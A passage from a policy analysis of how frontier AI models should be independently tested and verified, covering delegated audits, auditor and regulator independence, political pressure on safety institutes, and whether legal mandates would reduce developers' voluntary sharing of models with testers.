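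The nine cases cannot show which arrangement works best, because the study records who does the auditing but not whether the audits prevent harm. Its recommendations therefore assume that arrangements common in comparable industries are sensible. The cases are also few, and politics and history shaped all of them. The paper is most useful for separating the kinds of work, which the American bills often combine.

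The FRONTIER Act goes against the advice of Stein and colleagues. Under the Act, private verifiers would review the most dangerous models and handle the most sensitive material, and no official could demand a model to test. Under Stein and colleagues' approach, the government would keep that work and could delegate the annual compliance audit. But the government would still pay for the expensive part, so delegating the audit would save only about $2 million a year. While there are five developers, the government might as well do the audit too.

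The best argument for delegation is that private verifiers can pay market salaries for skilled staff, and several of them could try different ways of testing. Suppose one verifier reports that a model solved 10 of the 20 hacking tasks in the worked example, and another gets the same model to solve 14. The regulator learns that the first method is too weak, which it might never discover if a single government team did all the testing.

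But that benefit appears only if two verifiers test the same model. The FRONTIER Act requires each very large developer to retain one verifier, and verifiers competing for clients could gain by being lenient. A government team could instead repeat a sample of their tests. Repeating four of the 20 model tests each year would take 400 person-weeks. That would require ten staff and $4 million, which H.R. 9363's budget could cover.

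Delegating checks would not create more experts, because private verifiers would recruit from the same small group as CAISI. Khan notes that a pool of qualified auditors barely exists. The regulator would also need people able to read what the verifiers send. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would generate at least nine documents a year: two assessments, two follow-up reports, one compliance audit and four quarterly summaries. Five developers would generate at least 45. If reading each one properly took four person-weeks, the work would occupy four or five specialists, not counting staff to handle incidents or licences.

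In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), NDTV reports. FINRA charges fees to American brokerage firms, writes rules for them and inspects them, under the supervision of the federal securities regulator. Such a body could pay staff more than federal limits allow and would not depend on annual spending laws. With only five members, though, each developer would have a large say in an organisation meant to inspect it, unless outsiders held most of the board seats.

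### What aviation and cloud security suggest

Stein and colleagues class aviation as a field where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. This describes the law better than daily practice, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the detailed certification work on its behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of delegated checks. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and an international review concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and barred it from delegating decisions on critical features until it had reviewed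 the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would respond.

Licensed AI verifiers would be outside organisations, so they should be more independent than Boeing's own staff. But the Boeing case still suggests that officials cannot tell which checks are safe to delegate if they do not understand a system well enough to notice when it has changed. AI developers often change models after testing, by adding tools or further training, so the government would need its own experts to decide which changes call for a new test.

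The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the precedent from cloud security. A company that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies usually hires an accredited assessor to check its security. Agencies decide whether to accept the service, and other agencies can reuse the results. Khan treats FedRAMP as the model behind OpenAI's certified assessors and points out that it exists to handle more work than frontier AI yet generates.

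FedRAMP assessors also check services against a detailed catalogue of security controls from NIST, with more than 300 for a service of moderate sensitivity. An AI verifier could check precise commitments in much the same way, but it would have no catalogue for judging whether a threshold was too high. The precedent supports delegating compliance checks once regulators have set minimum content for frameworks and there are many developers, but it offers little support for delegating reviews of whether frameworks are adequate.

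### Classified computing, clearances and the first 180 days

Tests that draw on classified information are the hardest to delegate because the questions, the answers and sometimes the model itself have to stay on computers approved for classified work.

OpenAI suggests that CAISI could build classified facilities, share those of other agencies or contract with a commercial provider. Sharing is probably the quickest, since the Energy Department's laboratories and the NSA already have secure computers and cleared staff. Agencies would still have to create the sharing arrangements that Khan found missing. H.R. 9363 sets aside no separate money for classified facilities, so the cost would come out of the same $20 million.

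New staff need security clearances too, and a top-secret clearance often takes most of a year. Even if a centre hired all its experts on the day the law passed, few of them might be cleared within six months. Borrowing cleared people from other agencies would help, and H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Secretary to report each year on staff shortages and on whether such temporary assignments could fill them.

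The bills also set early deadlines. Under H.R. 9363, the Secretary would have three months to appoint a director, and NIST, acting through that director, would have 180 days from enactment to publish the definition of a covered system. A director appointed on the last permitted day would have about three months, roughly as long as Fall stayed in the job, to agree on the definition with several other agencies.

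The FRONTIER Act requires more in the same 180 days. The Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers and criteria for when a changed model needs a new public report. The office would also have to set up confidential channels for incident reports. If the Secretary took 30 days to appoint someone and the public had 60 days to comment on the draft rules, the new office would have 90 days to hire staff, write the drafts, answer the comments and issue the final versions. The June draft gave most of these duties to CAISI, which already has some staff.

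Khan sees this as a common way for new agencies to underdeliver. Each task is new, and all of them compete for the same few experts. OpenAI recommends adding responsibilities gradually, as staff and money arrive. In the FRONTIER Act, Congress could put the framework requirements first and allow a year for the licensing rules, because existing frameworks and state laws offer models to copy for the framework requirements. It could also start the deadlines when the Under Secretary is appointed, but a Secretary who disliked the scheme could then delay it indefinitely by appointing nobody.

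## Independence from companies and from ministers

Even a well-staffed verifier may clear a dangerous model if the developer can switch to a more lenient verifier, or if a minister can dismiss the official who relies on the verifier's findings. Governments can reduce developers' influence by choosing and paying verifiers themselves, but this makes the verifiers more dependent on whoever is in office.

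### Auditors that the company chooses and pays

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

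Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. The factories then cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

Competition can also make auditors more lenient. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). They found that garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

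Neither study involved AI. The FRONTIER Act includes only some of the changes that worked in Gujarat, and the researchers there changed several rules at once, so their results cannot fully separate the effects of each. A second team can also repeat a chimney reading much more easily than a judgement about whether safeguards are adequate, though test scores and logs are closer to chimney readings.

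| | Gujarat's new rules | FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Random assignment | Developer | Developer, from those with a licence |
| Who pays | Central fund | Developer | Presumably the developer |
| Limits on pay | Fixed fee, later a reward for accuracy | Pay cannot depend on the result | Left to regulations |
| Repeat checks | Random sample | None | Only if the Under Secretary orders one |

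The ban on pay that depends on the result stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The ban on financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in its client, but the auditor may still depend on the client's fees. Both bans apply only to compliance auditors. Licensed verifiers do more sensitive work, but the House text leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations, which must require them to disclose their funding and revenue and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. Disclosure helps a regulator spot a verifier that depends on one client, but a self-audit is weak protection.

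Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Repeat checks would also help. Suppose a licensed verifier has three clients that each pay $3 million a year. It gets a score of 14 in the worked example's hacking test, where the developer reported 10, and thinks there is an even chance that the developer will switch to a rival if the verifier reports the higher score. Reporting it would therefore cost the verifier an expected $1.5 million in annual fees.

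If the verifier confirms the false score and officials find out, it loses its licence and all $9 million. Lying is profitable if the chance of discovery is below one in six. If officials repeated one test in five at random and those repeats always caught false scores, lying would cost an expected $1.8 million, so the verifier would make slightly more by being honest.

Lawsuits might also encourage honest auditing. Bullock expects that, without close regulation, little except the uncertain threat of liability would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. But the FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers immunity from most suits over catastrophic harm.

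The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would also have to evaluate verifiers' independence from the industry in its annual report and recommend changes. The head of the GAO has a 15-year term and works for Congress, so the Commerce Secretary could not suppress a critical report. But the GAO's recommendations would not be binding, and its first report would be due within a year of enactment, probably before any verifier has started work.

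### Methods and staff from the labs

A verifier can be honest and still use a test that favours the developers. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure how far AI is improving itself, using data the developers supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's own standard. She accepts that CAISI needs the labs' expertise, but proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final decision on their content to the public body.

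Publishing the test methods would let outsiders object if, for example, a method gave a model only one attempt at each hacking task. The government cannot publish classified tests, but experts with security clearances from outside the labs could review them.

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling until 2010, was too close to the industry. It adopted many safety standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission found that these standards had increasingly reflected what the least careful companies would accept. The agency also collected billions of dollars a year in royalties from the companies it regulated, and the commission concluded that the agency's interest in this revenue had undermined safety oversight.

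The independence of individual staff was also a problem. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that one inspector had inspected a company four times while negotiating a job with it, and had found no violations. Federal law already barred officials from working on matters that affected a company they were negotiating to join, but the law was ineffective without someone to enforce it.

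Khan thinks movement between AI labs and government is close to unavoidable, because few people elsewhere know how to test frontier models. She therefore wants recusal rules, firewalls against conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, none of which OpenAI's blueprint specifies. Federal employees must already normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, and after leaving they may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they worked on. But a CAISI tester could generally still join a developer soon after testing its models, and these rules do not cover a private verifier's staff.

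Recusal leaves most staff available for each review if they come from several labs. Suppose an institute has 20 testers, four from each of five developers. If testers stay out of reviews of their former employers, 16 can work on each review. A ban on hiring anyone who had worked at a lab in the past two years might exclude all 20. Recusal would work badly if one lab had supplied most of the team.

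Owning shares in a former employer creates a stronger conflict of interest than having old friends there, because a critical report could reduce the tester's wealth. Federal employees must generally sell such shares or stay out of decisions that affect them. Shares in private AI companies can be hard to sell, so a testing institute may need to arrange sales before people start work. A verification law could apply the federal rule to private verifiers' staff and ban them from joining a developer within a year of reviewing it.

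### When the government buys the same models

Governments also use the models they would be checking. The Pentagon plans to add new models to GenAI.mil, the generative AI hub it opened in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who oversees the Pentagon's main AI office, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, whose recommendations are to cover safety standards.

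A department that relies on a model has a reason to resist a finding that would stop it from using the model. Like the drilling regulator's royalties, this interest can influence officials without anyone taking a bribe. But the department also has a reason to want flaws found, since its own staff will suffer from them, so its influence could either weaken or strengthen verification.

The NSA, which would test models under the American AI Security Act and Senator Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, belongs to the War Department. It also breaks into foreign networks, so it might prefer to keep quiet about a model's hacking ability that it could use. The FRONTIER Act's conflict-of-interest rules cover verifiers and auditors, not agencies that buy models. Congress could deny purchasing officials access to draft findings and require the evaluator to disclose government contracts with the developer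 under review.

In February 2025 the British department that houses UK AISI announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services, on the day the institute was renamed. The institute was also to work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, warned at the time that superficial checks could clear models for defence use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation insulated from industry partnerships.

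### Appointing and dismissing the responsible official

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary appoint anyone as Under Secretary without the Senate's approval, which the department's other under secretaries need. Requiring confirmation would make the nominee answer questions at a public hearing and disclose financial interests. It would also let the Democratic Senate majority that takes office in January reject a nominee who opposed the scheme. But it would delay the appointment, and a president who disliked the law could leave the post to an acting official.

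The Secretary may have conflicts of interest too. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. Investigators have published no finding on this allegation. The Secretary would also decide on emergency orders against models, including those of Nvidia's largest customers. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers the holdings of an official's spouse and minor children but not those of adult children, and the bill adds no stricter rule for the Secretary.

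Fixed terms were once a standard way to protect regulators. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump had lawfully fired a Federal Trade Commission member without cause (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The decision overturned a 1935 precedent. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. In a separate case that day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence.

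A fixed term for the Under Secretary would therefore offer little protection from the president. Making the office a separate agency would not prevent dismissal either, though it could give the office its own budget and let it report directly to Congress. The June draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST but placed it under a director appointed by the Secretary, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That change might have made the centre less independent, because the Senate confirms the head of NIST.

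Congress may have more room to protect an official from dismissal if that official only tests models and reports the results. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* describes the ruling as covering officers of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. Older cases let Congress limit the dismissal of subordinate officials with narrow duties and no role in making policy. It is uncertain whether those cases still protect anyone, but they add to the argument for separating the tester from the regulator.

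The removal of Collin Burns as CAISI's director, reportedly over his past work for Anthropic, shows why written rules on conflicts of interest matter. Commerce gave a milder account, telling Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that it had simply chosen someone else while Burns was joining.

Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, so concern about his independence was legitimate. If a published rule had required every candidate from a lab to step aside from their former employer's cases for two years, the administration could have applied it, or would have had to explain why it was not enough. Without such a rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the administration was managing a conflict of interest or punishing a company it was in dispute with.

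Britain's Parliament could give a regulator's head a fixed term without the American constitutional problem, but ministers can still apply pressure. Although the Competition and Markets Authority is an independent statutory body, ministers pushed out its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, in January 2025 because they wanted more emphasis on economic growth. They replaced him on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business.

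### Changing the mission and withholding results

A new administration can also keep the staff but change their task, which is harder if a statute lists their duties. According to ExecutiveGov, Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence" applied to non-statutory documents, so an office named in an act of Congress could have kept its legal name. But a duty to examine particular risks matters much more than a name. Without such a duty, a minister can tell the staff to drop biology or deception, as Kyle did with bias in his letter to UK AISI.

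The American centre's findings may also reach the White House before anyone else. According to CNA, a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce was a reason to move the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Better coordination is a reasonable aim, but critics quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry.

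The story compares the centre with the federal car-safety agency, which publishes its crash-test results. A duty to publish would protect findings even after a director had left, because a court can order an agency to do what the law requires. Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" release evaluations but does not have to, so a court would have little to enforce. An agency could still satisfy a publication duty with a bland summary, so the law should specify what to publish, such as the model tested, the number of attempts, the score and the threshold in the developer's framework. Dangerous details could go to congressional committees with security clearance.

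The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers' reports harder for officials to suppress, because developers would have to publish redacted copies.

### Certificates granted or withheld for political reasons

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 show how hard it can be to separate safety from politics. The White House said it had earlier threatened controls after a foreign organisation with Chinese Communist Party ties gained access to Mythos. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that the company had failed to appreciate "ideological differences". One anonymous remark does not prove a political motive, but companies would have similar suspicions if the same department could refuse them a certificate.

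Private verifiers give ministers less direct control over the judgement, since the verifier writes the opinion. But officials could still use their power over a verifier's licence to put pressure on it. The FRONTIER Act calls for procedures to form expert panels that advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. A panel is a useful check only if its members are independent and its advice is public, and the bill guarantees neither. Under general administrative law, a federal licence holder gets notice, and usually a chance to correct the problem, before losing the licence, so a verifier would have grounds to challenge a sudden revocation.

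The Secretary would also have the final say on emergency orders, even if the Under Secretary disagreed. If the department had published methods that applied, the Secretary would have to use them to prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding. A Secretary could therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods. Congress could fix this by requiring a technical assessment in every case, with the Under Secretary's advice attached.

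Favouritism towards a developer would be harder to challenge than hostility. A company can go to court over a final order against it, but no company would sue because the Secretary declined to issue one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A verifier could refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, who would be free to do nothing. Requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would at least record who decided to let the model run.

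Assigning verifiers by lottery would limit the influence of both companies and ministers. The Under Secretary could draw each developer's verifier at random from the licensed organisations for a three-year term, with a fee set in advance and paid from a levy on developers. Developers could then not choose a lenient verifier, and officials could not assign a friendly one to a favoured company. The Under Secretary would still decide which organisations were in the draw. The draw would also need several organisations, so that enough remained for each developer after those with conflicts of interest were excluded.

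## Whether a mandate would end voluntary access

Opponents of a mandate argue that it would leave government institutes with less to examine than they have now, because developers would stop sharing anything the law did not require.

### The case against compulsion

Under their voluntary testing agreements, CAISI and UK AISI can get help from a developer's engineers as well as a copy of a model. The engineers can explain how the model works, suggest where it might fail and answer questions that legislators would not have thought to include in a statute. They can speak candidly because the institutes cannot fine anyone. If an institute could check compliance, company lawyers would have to treat every answer as possible evidence. The institute would still get whatever the law required, but it would lose the informal warnings that help testers decide where to look.

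The Tony Blair Institute wrote that becoming a regulator "would threaten [UK AISI's] status as a trusted, independent technical body". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate regulator, but it accepts that voluntary cooperation made UK AISI's work possible and needs protection.

In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that UK AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything similar. Sandle's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* reports that he would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

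If voluntary access ended, useful testing could be lost. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Both institutes depend on voluntary access, so legal powers cannot explain the difference, but UK AISI's much larger budget and staff might.

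### When a company shares

A company will share something voluntarily if it expects to gain more than it loses:

*B* > *C* + *p* × *F*

*B* is the benefit, such as learning about a flaw before attackers do. *C* is the commercial cost, including staff time, delay and the risk of a leak. The expected legal cost is the chance *p* that the disclosure leads to a penalty, times the size of the penalty, *F*.

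A mandate can change all of these. In the worked example, the developer reported a score of 10 after giving its model one attempt at each hacking task. Suppose the developer could give the institute the unreleased model, the test logs, and an engineer's note saying that the model often succeeds on a second attempt. A new law requires the developer to hand over the model and the logs, and lets officials use anything they receive. Each disclosure then has a 5% chance of leading to a $20 million penalty, an expected cost of $1 million. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

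| Item | Law | Benefit | Commercial cost | Expected legal cost | Net gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | No mandate | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Unreleased model | Mandate | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.9 |
| Engineer's note | No mandate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Engineer's note | Mandate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Test logs | No mandate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Test logs | Mandate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.3 |

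Under a mandate, the benefit of sharing the model falls because a developer gets less credit for doing what the law requires. The commercial cost also falls because rivals have to wait for their tests too. Sharing the model is still profitable, even before counting any fine for refusing. Sharing the logs loses the developer $1.3 million, but it will hand them over if refusing carries an expected fine of $5 million.

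On these figures, the institute gains the logs under the mandate, which it needs for a compliance check, and loses the engineer's note, which would have led testers to allow more attempts. A competent tester might allow ten attempts anyway, which would make the loss small. The loss would be larger if the note described a flaw that nobody outside the company would think to look for.

The model's result depends on how useful the testing is. If the benefit under a mandate were only $1.5 million, the company would lose $0.1 million overall by sharing, and would share only to avoid the fine for refusing. The objection that a mandate would end voluntary access is therefore somewhat weaker for an institute that finds real flaws, and UK AISI is better placed than CAISI.

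### Refusals without a mandate

Companies have withheld models from UK AISI when it had no power over them. In 2024, within months of the companies' promises at Bletchley, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports of missing access. About five weeks after Narayan's interview, it emerged that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access and that this was the first time UK AISI had been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 25 September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get new models from either company.

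Ministers had little they could threaten in response. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the Mythos report in Parliament, and Burnham replied that AI could be both a risk to national security and a source of solutions. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

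Anthropic had not explained its decision when ITPro reported it. The reason may have been the Trump administration's reported request that developers not share new models with Britain. If so, the refusals are weak evidence of how companies weigh legal risk, though they still show that access can end without a mandate.

A British mandate might not have prevented this. If Washington had used export controls instead of a request, a company could have been unable to obey both governments. In July, a Commons committee had warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies", according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). But Washington's request was informal, so a legal duty in Britain would have given Anthropic a good reason to refuse it.

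A mandate can set a minimum level of access, but only as far as the developer's home government allows. The United States does not have this problem with its own companies, which could hardly leave their home market to avoid a test. The objection that a mandate would end voluntary access is therefore weaker against a US federal mandate than against a British one.

Voluntary access also comes with conditions. According to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, UK AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and some express their worries about new models only in private. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. Concerns raised in private may help a developer fix its model, but they give the public little assurance that the developer follows its framework.

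Critics also doubt that voluntary access achieves enough to justify forgoing a mandate in order to preserve it. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national-security oversight, MeriTalk reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute objects that UK AISI's testing is disconnected from regulatory action. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

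### How companies have responded to compulsion

In spring 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to voluntary testing by CAISI. The announcement came one day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory reviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The companies had presumably been negotiating for some time, so the reports probably did not prompt the agreements, but the prospect of compulsory reviews did not make them withdraw.

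OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress for compulsory evaluation. A company that requests a legal duty is unlikely to respond to it by cutting off testers' voluntary access. But OpenAI's preferred evaluator could not block a release, and its plan would override state laws, which would benefit the company considerably. Its request shows that it would accept a mandate on those terms, but perhaps not a stricter one.

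The EU provides the most direct evidence, because its regulator can fine the same companies. Most leading developers signed the Code of Practice knowing these powers were coming. OpenAI's June blueprint lists signing the Code and the AI industry's partnership with UK AISI as examples of international cooperation, and does not suggest that one threatens the other.

Voluntary sharing also continued after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. Anthropic and OpenAI were letting ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, test their models in September, and both reportedly volunteered documents about the summer's hacking incidents before any formal request.

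Supporters of the objection can point to the same events. The AI Office reportedly found the volunteered documents insufficient, as one would expect if the companies' lawyers had become careful. Meta refused to sign the Code. In 2024 it had also withheld from the EU a new model that handled images, citing unpredictable regulation, though its dispute was mainly about data protection. The Commission has not yet fined any developer under these rules, and a company that cooperates now may stop after the first penalty.

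### Separating the tester from the enforcer

A legislature could let one body collect information and another impose penalties. American aviation has worked this way for 50 years. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

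The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports with FAA funding.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send NASA accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details from the reports before sharing them. FAA rules bar the FAA from using these reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA can still pursue a violation it discovers another way, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the person reported to NASA within ten days, acted inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years.

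NASA has received about two million confidential aviation safety reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. The FAA kept inspecting and could still punish violations throughout that time, so strong enforcement by one agency did not stop people from confiding in another. However, the total does not show how candid the reports are, and pilots have a selfish reason to file because they are promised a waived penalty.

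NASA's arrangement for keeping pilots' reports anonymous would be harder to apply to AI companies. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, but the United States has about five frontier developers, so a description of a model's flaw would often identify the company. The arrangement would work better for individual employees. An engineer could tell a neutral body about a near miss in a test environment, and the body could warn the other developers without revealing who had reported it.

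The FAA has a separate programme for companies, in which an airline that discloses its own violation and fixes it can avoid a fine. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 jets, but an FAA supervisor allowed it to keep flying some of them before inspecting them. The airline eventually paid $7.5 million. An AI developer given similar protection should lose it if it does not promptly correct what it reports.

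Separating the two bodies does little to reduce the legal risk if the tester forwards everything it learns, which is the weakness in the Tony Blair Institute's plan for UK AISI. A rule would have to limit what the tester may pass on. Under such a rule, the tester in the example could send the regulator its own test scores and the compulsory logs but not the engineer's note.

A body can also have the power to demand evidence without the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot fine an airline. Federal law keeps the Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits. UK AISI could have similar powers, with a separate regulator to enforce the rules. This would address more of the Tony Blair Institute's concern than making the testers regulators, and the testers would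 not have to depend on developers inviting them in.

### Barring the use of volunteered information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share "cyber threat indicators", technical traces of an attack such as the address of a hostile server. It protects companies that follow its procedures from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests. Regulators cannot use the information against a company's lawful activities, though they can use it to inform general rules on information security. H.R. 9363 has a similar bar on regulatory use.

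The Department of Homeland Security opened an automated exchange for cyber threat indicators in 2016. Its inspector general reported in 2024 that the number shared through the exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, even though the legal protections for sharing them had not changed. One reason was that an important federal contributor had stopped sending data because of security concerns.

In terms of the condition above, the legal risk of taking part stayed low while the benefit shrank. The figure is better evidence that an exchange needs useful content than that companies had become less candid. It also leaves out sharing by telephone and through private industry groups. The Act's protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, but a government shutdown during the same weeks makes it hard to tell how much companies relied on them.

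A threat indicator also usually describes an attacker, but the test logs that H.R. 9363 would protect may prove that the developer broke its own framework. A developer might volunteer a damaging document so that nobody could use it against the developer later.

Legislators can avoid this by applying the bar only to material outside the compulsory list and by stating that officials may use whatever they find independently. The company could then share the engineer's note safely and would gain $0.3 million by doing so, as it did before the mandate. If the note led the institute to rerun the test with ten attempts per task, the regulator could still act on the resulting score of 14.

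### Keeping the compulsory list short

Companies can plan for a short list of demands more easily than for an open-ended power. The American AI Security Act comes close to a short list by specifying materials. The EU's Article 91 is more open-ended, so a developer in Europe must assume officials could ask for almost any document.

For a regulator to verify that a developer follows its safety framework, the list of what the developer must provide would need to include the model with its safeguards off and the records that a compliance check relies on, such as test logs and the safety committee's papers. It could leave out engineers' informal notes and early research. The regulator would also need a way to get more if it had specific evidence of a breach, preferably with a judge's approval. Otherwise, a developer could hide evidence by keeping it out of the listed documents.

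Some companies would give only what the mandate listed. Staff might also write less in committee papers once they knew a regulator would read them. A duty to record the reasons for each threshold determination would help, but no law can make people write down their doubts. A protected channel for volunteered notes is probably the best available remedy, and the aviation programme gives some reason to expect people would use it.

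### What would test the objection

Experience in aviation and cybersecurity shows that these designs can work, or fail, among thousands of participants, but not how five rival companies would behave. The direct evidence from AI is a few refusals in Britain, a few agreements in the United States and four months of enforcement in Europe. This evidence counts against the claim that a mandate would end access to models. It hardly tests the claim that a mandate would make companies less candid, because outsiders cannot see what engineers tell the institutes.

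Institutes could make the claim testable by publishing a few figures each year: how many models they received before release, how many days they had to test them, how often developers switched off safeguards for testing, and how many flaws developers fixed as a result. None of these would reveal a trade secret. Suppose an institute received nine of ten new models both before and after a mandate, but the number of flaws fixed fell from 30 to 10. The mandate would not have reduced access, but it might have made developers less candid. The fall could also mean that the models had become safer or that the institute had lost good staff.

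The figures need to start before the law takes effect, to provide a baseline. Europe may provide an earlier test. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents, and that company then stops giving ENISA new models while its rivals continue, that would be the strongest evidence yet for the objection. Continued sharing after a fine would greatly weaken it.
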